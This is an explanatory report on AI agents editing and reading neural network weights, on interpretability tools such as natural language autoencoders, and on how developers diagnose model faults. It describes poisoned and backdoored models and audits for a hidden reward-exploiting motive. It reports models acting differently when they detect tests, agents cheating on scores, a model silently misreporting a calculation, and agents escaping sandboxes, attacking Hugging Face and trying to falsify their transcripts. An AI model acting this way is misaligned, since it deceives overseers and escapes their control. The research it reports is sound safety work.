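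Kundu also asked Claude to repair two small networks that each control a vehicle. One drives a car that has to swing back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill, but the network always pushed right and the car never reached the top. After Claude's edits, it succeeded in 99.9 to 100 per cent of attempts. The other network kept a spacecraft hovering above the ground instead of landing it, and Claude's best edit raised its success rate from 0 to 85.6 per cent.

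These edits replaced what the networks had learned instead of correcting it. For the car, Claude made one neuron detect the direction of motion by setting its activation to tanh(1000v), where v is the car's velocity. Because tanh is close to 1 for large positive numbers and close to −1 for large negative ones, the neuron's output depends on the car's direction and hardly at all on its speed. The network then pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which is a textbook solution. For the spacecraft, Claude rebuilt a published landing program from memory. In nine of the ten edits it disconnected the trained neurons, and in the tenth it overrode them. Disconnecting or overriding neurons in a language model could also remove unrelated abilities.

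### Three searches and sixteen edits

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, had Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B in 16 separate searches. They did not let it change the final normalisation step or the weights that produce the token scores, which ruled out Claude's approach. In each search, Astra could make 50 requests to run the model, and it chose its final edit without seeing the test questions.

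Three of the searches aimed to improve the smaller model's mathematics, and all three ended with changes to the MLP in the last layer:

| Search | Weights changed | Change in MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,023 | +29.5 points |
| Second | 1,037,572 | +5.0 points |
| Third | 1,981,083 | +27.3 points |

In the first search, Astra edited the output of a single neuron, number 507. It calculated a direction, u, that points from words of progress, such as "Therefore", towards words of doubt, such as "Wait" and "However". The edit subtracts a × u from the layer's output, where a is the neuron's activity. If the activity is 2, the edit subtracts 2u, which makes the words of doubt less likely. Astra had a reason for choosing this direction and for each of the other two edits, but one of those two barely helped.

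The next table gives the smaller and larger models' scores before and after editing, on questions Astra had not seen. An asterisk means Astra discarded the edit and kept the original weights.

| Test | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.4% → 37.8% | 97.7% → 97.4%* |
| Following instructions | 21.4% → 58.1% | 89.3% → 91.1% |
| Scientific calculations | 1.4% → 18.5% | 72.5% → 75.5% |
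| Graduate-level science | 25.3% → 29.7% | 80.1% → 81.1%* |
| General knowledge | 34.2% → 35.1%* | 82.9% → 82.2%* |
| Medicine | 10.6% → 10.8%* | 34.6% → 33.5%* |
| Scientific programming | 0% → 0% | 1.5% → 3.1% |

All the large improvements were in the smaller model, and the scores for knowledge and medicine hardly changed. The larger model's programming score rose because it solved two of 65 problems instead of one.

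Results were often much better on the practice questions than on the test. The larger model's mathematics score rose by almost 30 points on the practice questions but fell slightly on the test. If an agent tries many edits on small samples and picks the best, some of the apparent gain will be luck. One edit for medical questions gained 17 points on 64 questions but only 6 on 128 new ones. Another medical edit cut unfinished answers from 502 to 296 out of 3,072, but the model got slightly fewer questions right. Finishing more answers therefore helps only if the model can already get them right.

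Astra kept the original weights in six of the 16 searches because it could not confirm an improvement. This is a useful safeguard, but it depends on having enough practice questions to confirm improvements.

Some edits had large effects beyond their target. The mathematics edit also raised the smaller model's score by 12.2 points for following instructions and by 20.1 points for scientific calculations, compared with 17.1 points from the edit Astra made specifically for scientific calculations. The most likely explanation is that the same loops had been interrupting all three kinds of answer. Hu and colleagues also found that some edits lowered scores on other tests. All seven tests measure what a model can do, so they would not detect a change in what it refuses to do, such as the one Tang and colleagues found after steering during training.

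These edits look more like the results of a guided search than of a detailed understanding of how the model works. In the larger model, for example, Astra switched off one attention head to improve graduate-level science and multiplied that same head's output by 2.5 to improve programming. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an agent may improve a benchmark score by searching for edits rather than by understanding the network.

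### Networks that can be turned back into code

The networks that Astra wrote itself are stronger evidence of understanding. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, asked it for networks that play a simple version of Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. Three attempts scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the MIT study. The MIT team's trained network of the same design scored 25, but other researchers have trained networks to score far higher.

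Astra did more than recall a network from its training data. The researchers invented two variants of the game, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. Networks that Astra wrote for these variants averaged 515, while its network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on them.

Goworek and colleagues then tested whether the networks could be decompiled, or translated back into readable code. They gave one of Astra's Breakout networks to Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, to a new copy of Astra. Both could analyse the weights with Python but were instructed not to run the network. Each wrote a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The programs also showed how the network plays. It ignores the bricks; two neurons follow the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there.

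Nanda and colleagues sought this kind of complete reading for modular addition, but Astra had made its network easy to read. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are non-zero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 neurons in its first layer. Some weights are as large as 1,000, so the neurons behave like on-off switches. In a trained network of the same design, nearly every weight is non-zero and none is larger than 9. Astra wrote a program as weights, and decompiling the network recovers that program. Nobody has shown that the same procedure would work on a trained network.

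The researchers found that earlier models could write a good strategy in Python but not as weights. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, wrote a program that scored 580 at Breakout and a network that scored about 31. The new ability therefore seems to be translating a strategy into weights, and it is much less useful when nobody can state the strategy as a program. For example, Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right 50 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for comparing each image with the average image of each digit and 97 per cent for ordinary training.

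*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) tested neural networks with weights written by AI models on 20 unpublished games. With a fixed network design, the best of these networks solved new levels in 56 per cent of attempts, while Python programs written by the four strongest models succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent. Networks trained on the sample levels succeeded in at most 11 per cent. The comparison with training is not quite fair, because the models that wrote the weights had seen each game's source code, while the training procedure had only the levels.

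The written networks were also fragile. Small random changes to the weights, about the size of one step of training, removed most of their success. Trying to improve such a network by training might therefore destroy it at the first step.

### Reading networks that training produced

Goworek and colleagues confirmed that Astra and Claude could name the game that each of the MIT team's four trained networks played. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models did no better than chance, so their answers depended on the weights. But most of the useful information was in the first layer.

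The inputs to these networks are squares on a ten-by-ten grid, with separate copies of the grid for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. Each training update changes a first-layer weight in proportion to its input. If an object never appears on a square, that input is always zero, and the weights attached to it stay close to their small starting values. The larger weights therefore mark where objects appeared during training. A person can see the same patterns in a simple heat map of the first layer, such as the paddle's row in Breakout or the corridors of the maze in Pac-Man.

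To test the limits of this, the researchers trained networks on three more games. Astra reconstructed the layouts well but usually missed the rules. In Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but missed that the player needs a separate action to hit a mole. In all three attempts at another game, it identified the game as Frogger, when it was actually a reversed Space Invaders in which the player is a falling asteroid. Someone editing the network would need to know how it responds to these rules.

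Kundu's results show one clear success and a similar limit. Claude correctly identified all ten untrained networks as untrained. It also examined language models trained on Python code, romanised Japanese or English, and in all 15 attempts it found the attention head that copies repeated text. But when asked what text the models had been trained on, it answered "English" every time. In one case it had measured a vocabulary that suited code, but explained the evidence away. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* found much the same in another kind of network, and describes the model's reading of weights as simple local arithmetic combined with prior expectations.

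Claude found the copying heads by multiplying tables of weights together, a standard method of circuit analysis. Neel Nanda describes Astra's results as "old school mechanistic interpretability research rather than anything spooky" in a post that Goworek and colleagues cite.

Takehi and colleagues had suggested that AI agents might find hidden problems in a model without running it. Goworek and colleagues tested this on small language models, some of which they had poisoned to write gibberish whenever a secret trigger word appears. Astra read the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as text and had to pick the poisoned one without any tools for calculation. In other tests, it compared adapters, small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour.

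| What Astra had to pick out | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of effort |

Guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 right about 17 per cent of the time, but at least 23 out of 32 right only about 1 per cent of the time. So there is good evidence that Astra could spot the first kind of model and the malicious adapters, but not that it could spot the other two.

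Astra never found a trigger or correctly described the harmful behaviour. Even for the models it always identified, its evidence was probably a side effect of the poisoning. Some rare tokens had clearly been active during training. Astra took them for the trigger, but they more likely came from the random gibberish. A developer could use such a warning to decide which model to investigate, but it would not help an editor work out which weights to change.

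### A benchmark with limited test runs

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, set 42 tasks that limit how often an agent can run the network it is editing, and forbid it altogether in the reading tasks. The agent cannot train the network either. These limits make it harder to succeed by trial and error. The score for each task is

S = G × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1r)

where G is the improvement on the task, D is the loss on tests of other abilities, u is the size of the edit, and r is the share of the allowed test runs that the agent used. All four run from 0 to 1. An edit that achieves half the possible improvement scores 0.5 if it has no costs. If it also lowers performance on other tests by 10 percentage points, the score is multiplied by 0.8 and falls to 0.4.

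| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repairing networks | 0.40 | 0.57 (on 9 of 13 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Writing networks | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Compressing networks | 0.21 | 0.22 |

On tasks that involved repairing a language model, no agent came close to matching a gradient-based repair. This is the most direct comparison with retraining, but it is not entirely equal. For half of the 42 tasks, Marasini and colleagues had to use methods or data unavailable to the agents to show that a solution exists, so some of those tasks may be impossible under the agents' rules. The scores are also lower bounds, because any run that an automatic check flagged as suspicious counted as zero until a person had reviewed it.

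The tasks on impossible edits test the difference between Qwen and Gemma. The agent should repair a model if a fault is blocking a skill it has, and refuse to edit a model that never learned the skill. All three Claude models scored about 0.5, roughly what guessing would give, and GPT-6.1-sol did worse, so today's models apparently can't tell from the weights alone whether there is anything to repair. In the Qwen study, test runs made the fault obvious because nearly every answer ended in a loop.

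### Debugging without retraining, or faster self-improvement

According to iXBT, Takehi and colleagues call their results early but see direct editing as a possible way to find and correct individual faults without a full round of training. The evidence supports a narrow version of this. Different AI models have repaired the same looping fault several times, and Kundu spent only $1.80 to $3.08 on Claude for each of the three Qwen edits, not counting the computer time for running Qwen. But when a repair amounts partly to a change of temperature, changing the temperature directly would cost even less. The studies have not shown a comparable gain in a strong model, or for a fault harder to notice than an answer that never ends.

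An agent's edits need the same checks as anyone else's. ROME uses a formula that limits an edit's effect on other facts, but an agent may use a different kind of edit each time, so a good record on past edits is weaker evidence about the next one. Developers would have to rely heavily on tests of the model's existing behaviour.

The campaign group PauseAI objects that this kind of editing speeds up dangerous self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable with less and less human involvement. An AI model can at least edit its own weights. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a 27-billion-parameter language model did so without gradients.

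Self-improvement would also require edits that add ability, and the results so far are discouraging. Gemma did not improve, the larger Qwen model gained at most 3 points on any test, and agents in WeightBench could not recognise when a model lacked a skill altogether. Goworek and colleagues add that having a leading AI model write a network may cost more than training one, though the cost of Kundu's repairs suggests that this applies more to building networks than to making small corrections. They also note that the MIT study did not test self-improvement. To test it, researchers would have to check whether a model becomes better at editing after it has edited itself, and whether the gains continue over several rounds.

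## How AI companies diagnose and correct faults in their own models

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. The researchers read the model's activations for clues to what in its training had caused the fault, rather than looking for weights to change as Astra did with Qwen's loops. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), published in May, describes the method they used.

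### Turning an activation into words

While a sparse autoencoder produces features that a person then has to label, a natural language autoencoder describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of English. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation vector, h, in the place where a token would normally go, and writes a description, z.
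2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector, r(z).

Training adjusts both models to reduce the average of this error:

L = ‖h − r(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary supervised training, with the original vectors as targets. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction. The researchers score the reconstructions from 0, which is no better than guessing the average activation every time, to 1, which is perfect. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30 per cent of the error from always guessing the average.

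A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both models on another Claude model's summaries of ordinary text. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. To check that the finished descriptions didn't contain a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, reordered them and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

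The verbaliser invents some details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Its claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than its specific claims, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions for neighbouring tokens. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they test in other ways.

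### From Russian answers to faulty examples

One of the English messages that Claude answered in Russian mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the model began to use it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to treat slight and misleading cues as evidence of the user's first language.

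This suggested that the cause was training data in which someone had translated a question into English but left the answer in the original language, such as Russian. A model that learns from many such pairs can lower its error by guessing the original language from traces left in the translation. The researchers looked for such pairs in Claude's training data and found them.

The reading therefore led the researchers to the training data, so they did not need to find the weights that produced the behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report what Anthropic did with the faulty examples or whether removing them stopped the switching. They predicted an odd kind of training example and then found it, which is good evidence, but retraining a model without those examples would be a stronger test. A simple program that compared the language of each question with the language of its answer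 would also have found the examples, but only if someone had thought to run it.

In another case, the researchers gave Claude a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to an answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude read the question, and it contributed more to the answer than the feature for the calculator's result. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where Claude misreported the result, so the researchers did not conclude that it had planned to deceive anyone.

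Natural language autoencoders can also produce a steering vector. The researchers edit a description, run the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and take the difference, Δ. They then add it to the activation:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. Claude normally ended a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit". When the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". But this worked only about half the time, and some of the new endings made little sense. For changing a model, it is so far a cruder tool than the directions that other researchers compute from pairs of answers.

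### Looking for a planted motive

The Russian answers were easy to notice, but hidden faults are harder to diagnose. Researchers study these with auditing games, in which they train a model to pursue a secret objective and ask an investigator to find it.

Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden fault for investigators to find. It first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study supposedly listed 52 biases in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. To succeed, an investigator has to discover that the model has these habits because it is exploiting known errors in its scoring.

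In 2025, AI agents could win this game with the help of a sparse autoencoder, but only if the autoencoder's training text included the invented documents. The autoencoder may have served mainly as an elaborate way to search for text that revealed the fault. A developer investigating a real fault may not know which documents matter, and there may be no specific documents to find.

For the 2026 test, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on general text. The investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and use various tools. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it found the model's motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had the natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data. Without that autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.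 In a typical success, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the natural language autoencoder described this as an example of known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive.

A 12 per cent success rate is more useful if a developer can repeat the audit. Ten independent attempts would have about a 72 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 26 per cent at a success rate of 3 per cent. But real attempts on one model would probably tend to fail for the same reasons, and the developer would still have to work out which of the ten reports was correct.

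The result also depended on the layer. Autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model often revealed individual biases but never the motive. When the investigator could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, it usually found the invented study by looking up "reward model", and the autoencoder gave it no advantage. Nobody tried to remove the motive after these audits, so it is unknown whether identifying it would have made the removal more precise.

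### Checking a model that may recognise the test

Developers usually judge a repair by testing the model's behaviour. The results are misleading if the model behaves better when its activations represent the situation as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of such representations in Claude Opus 4.6 by reading descriptions of its activations at 50 random points in each answer. Anthropic reports these signs on 26 per cent of problems in a popular programming benchmark and in 16 per cent of tests for destructive actions while coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was below 1 per cent in ordinary conversations.

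There is no ground truth for what a model represents, but the measure mostly changed as expected. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards representing its situation as a test and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the test questions to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it the same. The measure is still rough. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, fewer cases were detectable from the measure than from the model's written remarks, probably because 50 points are a small sample of a long answer.

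The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which documents its safety testing, describes a more direct check. Anthropic's researchers subtracted the model's activations on prompts that said it was having a conversation from its activations on prompts that said it was being tested. They then suppressed the resulting direction while the model ran, much as others have done with persona vectors, and repeated the safety tests.

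Suppressing this direction moderately increased bad behaviour in automated audits, mostly cooperation with users who tried to misuse the model or with instructions designed for misuse. Suppressing random directions, or three others related to testing or fiction, had much smaller effects. Anthropic suggests this could be because the model is more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than in tests, or because noticing a test is part of how it recognises misuse in any setting.

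The blackmail rate stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers suppressed. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the suppression was incomplete. A second model, trained to answer questions about activations, still often detected signs that Claude represented the blackmail scenario as a test.

Anthropic also compared several versions of the model saved during training and inspected the features whose activity had changed most. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy had become more active on tests of honesty, as expected from the honesty training. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content had also become more active across a wide range of tests. The same comparison on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had shown a large increase in features related to being tested. This method can find side effects that nobody has written a test for, but only if the dictionary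 contains a feature for them and a person recognises what it means.

OpenAI's published methods rely more on what its models do. Its *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests for known faults, observation of models in use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. In one study, OpenAI found that models that often reason about a test's purpose were more likely to respect warnings in real use than in comparable tests. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look worse as well as better. But models that did better on the test also tended to do better in use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models.

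### Ten faults corrected by trial and error

Developers can also correct many faults without diagnosing them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and giving in to jailbreaks, in small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it on the target model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. They could not see the test questions, use benchmark data or train the target on answers from a stronger model. A separate program rejected any method that clearly worsened the target's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

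Between three and five benchmarks measured each fault. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. The scoring program combined n benchmarks by multiplying their shares and taking the nth root. Three shares of 0.5 give 0.5, while shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is also 0.5, so an agent could not succeed by improving one benchmark and ignoring another.

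The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's result on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they helped in almost every case when another AI model tried to provoke the fault in conversation. They also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults the researchers addressed. However, the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing a score, and each winning method was the best of about 150.

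Every method was a program that retrained the model and returned new weights. The rules allowed any intervention, including reading or changing activations during training, but the ranking depended only on the model's answers. An agent could win without explaining why the fault occurred or which weights produced it. This is strong evidence that developers can reduce a fault without first understanding it, provided they can measure it.

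Good measurement was essential because the improvement did not carry over to other tests when the agents worked with only one benchmark. Some agents also tried to cheat, for example by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs and excluded those results. The checks for side effects covered three general abilities, so they could have missed changes in other behaviour.

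Developers have no obvious way to begin this approach when they don't know what to measure. For example, a developer who had noticed only the chocolate in Claude Haiku's case could train that habit away and leave the planted motive in place. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a related problem. Much alignment research consists of tasks that people find hard to judge, and automated work on them could contain errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a repair that had failed.

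### Two research teams change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to practical tasks in late 2025, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models completely by splitting them into interpretable parts and explaining how those parts interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the previous year the team had turned to work likely to help with safety within 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research into how models think and generalise.

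One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may be becoming a less dependable record. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is the need to investigate real incidents, since Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on knowing what the model represented when it acted.

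Without interpretability tools, investigators have to rely on records of what a model wrote, as an incident at OpenAI shows. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and the messages they had exchanged. The agents had looked for ways to falsify those transcripts, and METR found small alterations in roughly 7 per cent of the ones it evaluated. The investigators could not run the main model again, and METR's 91-page report does not contain the word "activation" or "interpretability".

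Reading activations might have given the investigators evidence that was harder for the agents to falsify. But OpenAI said that its ordinary monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, so this simpler tool would apparently have been enough to stop the attack.

The compute required also limits how far companies can rely on the newer natural language autoencoders, which write about 500 tokens for every activation they describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use them on every token in a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens, or to monitor a whole training run. Probes and sparse autoencoders need much less compute, so a company might use them to find suspicious passages and generate the longer descriptions only for those.

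The practical work still depends on tools from the longer programme. To check a description of Claude's calculation, the researchers compared it with a graph of features. The verbaliser is itself a language model that nobody fully understands, and it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. It also describes what is present at one point in the computation but cannot explain the algorithm that produced it, and the algorithm matters more to someone who wants to edit weights.

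A model may also be unable to describe some of its faults, such as a hidden trigger, and a verbaliser that began as a copy of that model could have the same limitation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that examining the mechanism directly might still reveal such a trigger.

How much effort the longer programme deserves depends partly on how hard it is. According to Astral Codex Ten, methods that had worked on very small models failed on real ones. Cammarata makes a more hopeful claim, that most neurons are readable in models with up to trillions of parameters. Zvi thinks that this work, if correct, makes some interpretability tasks look easier but does not mean that researchers are about to solve the whole problem.
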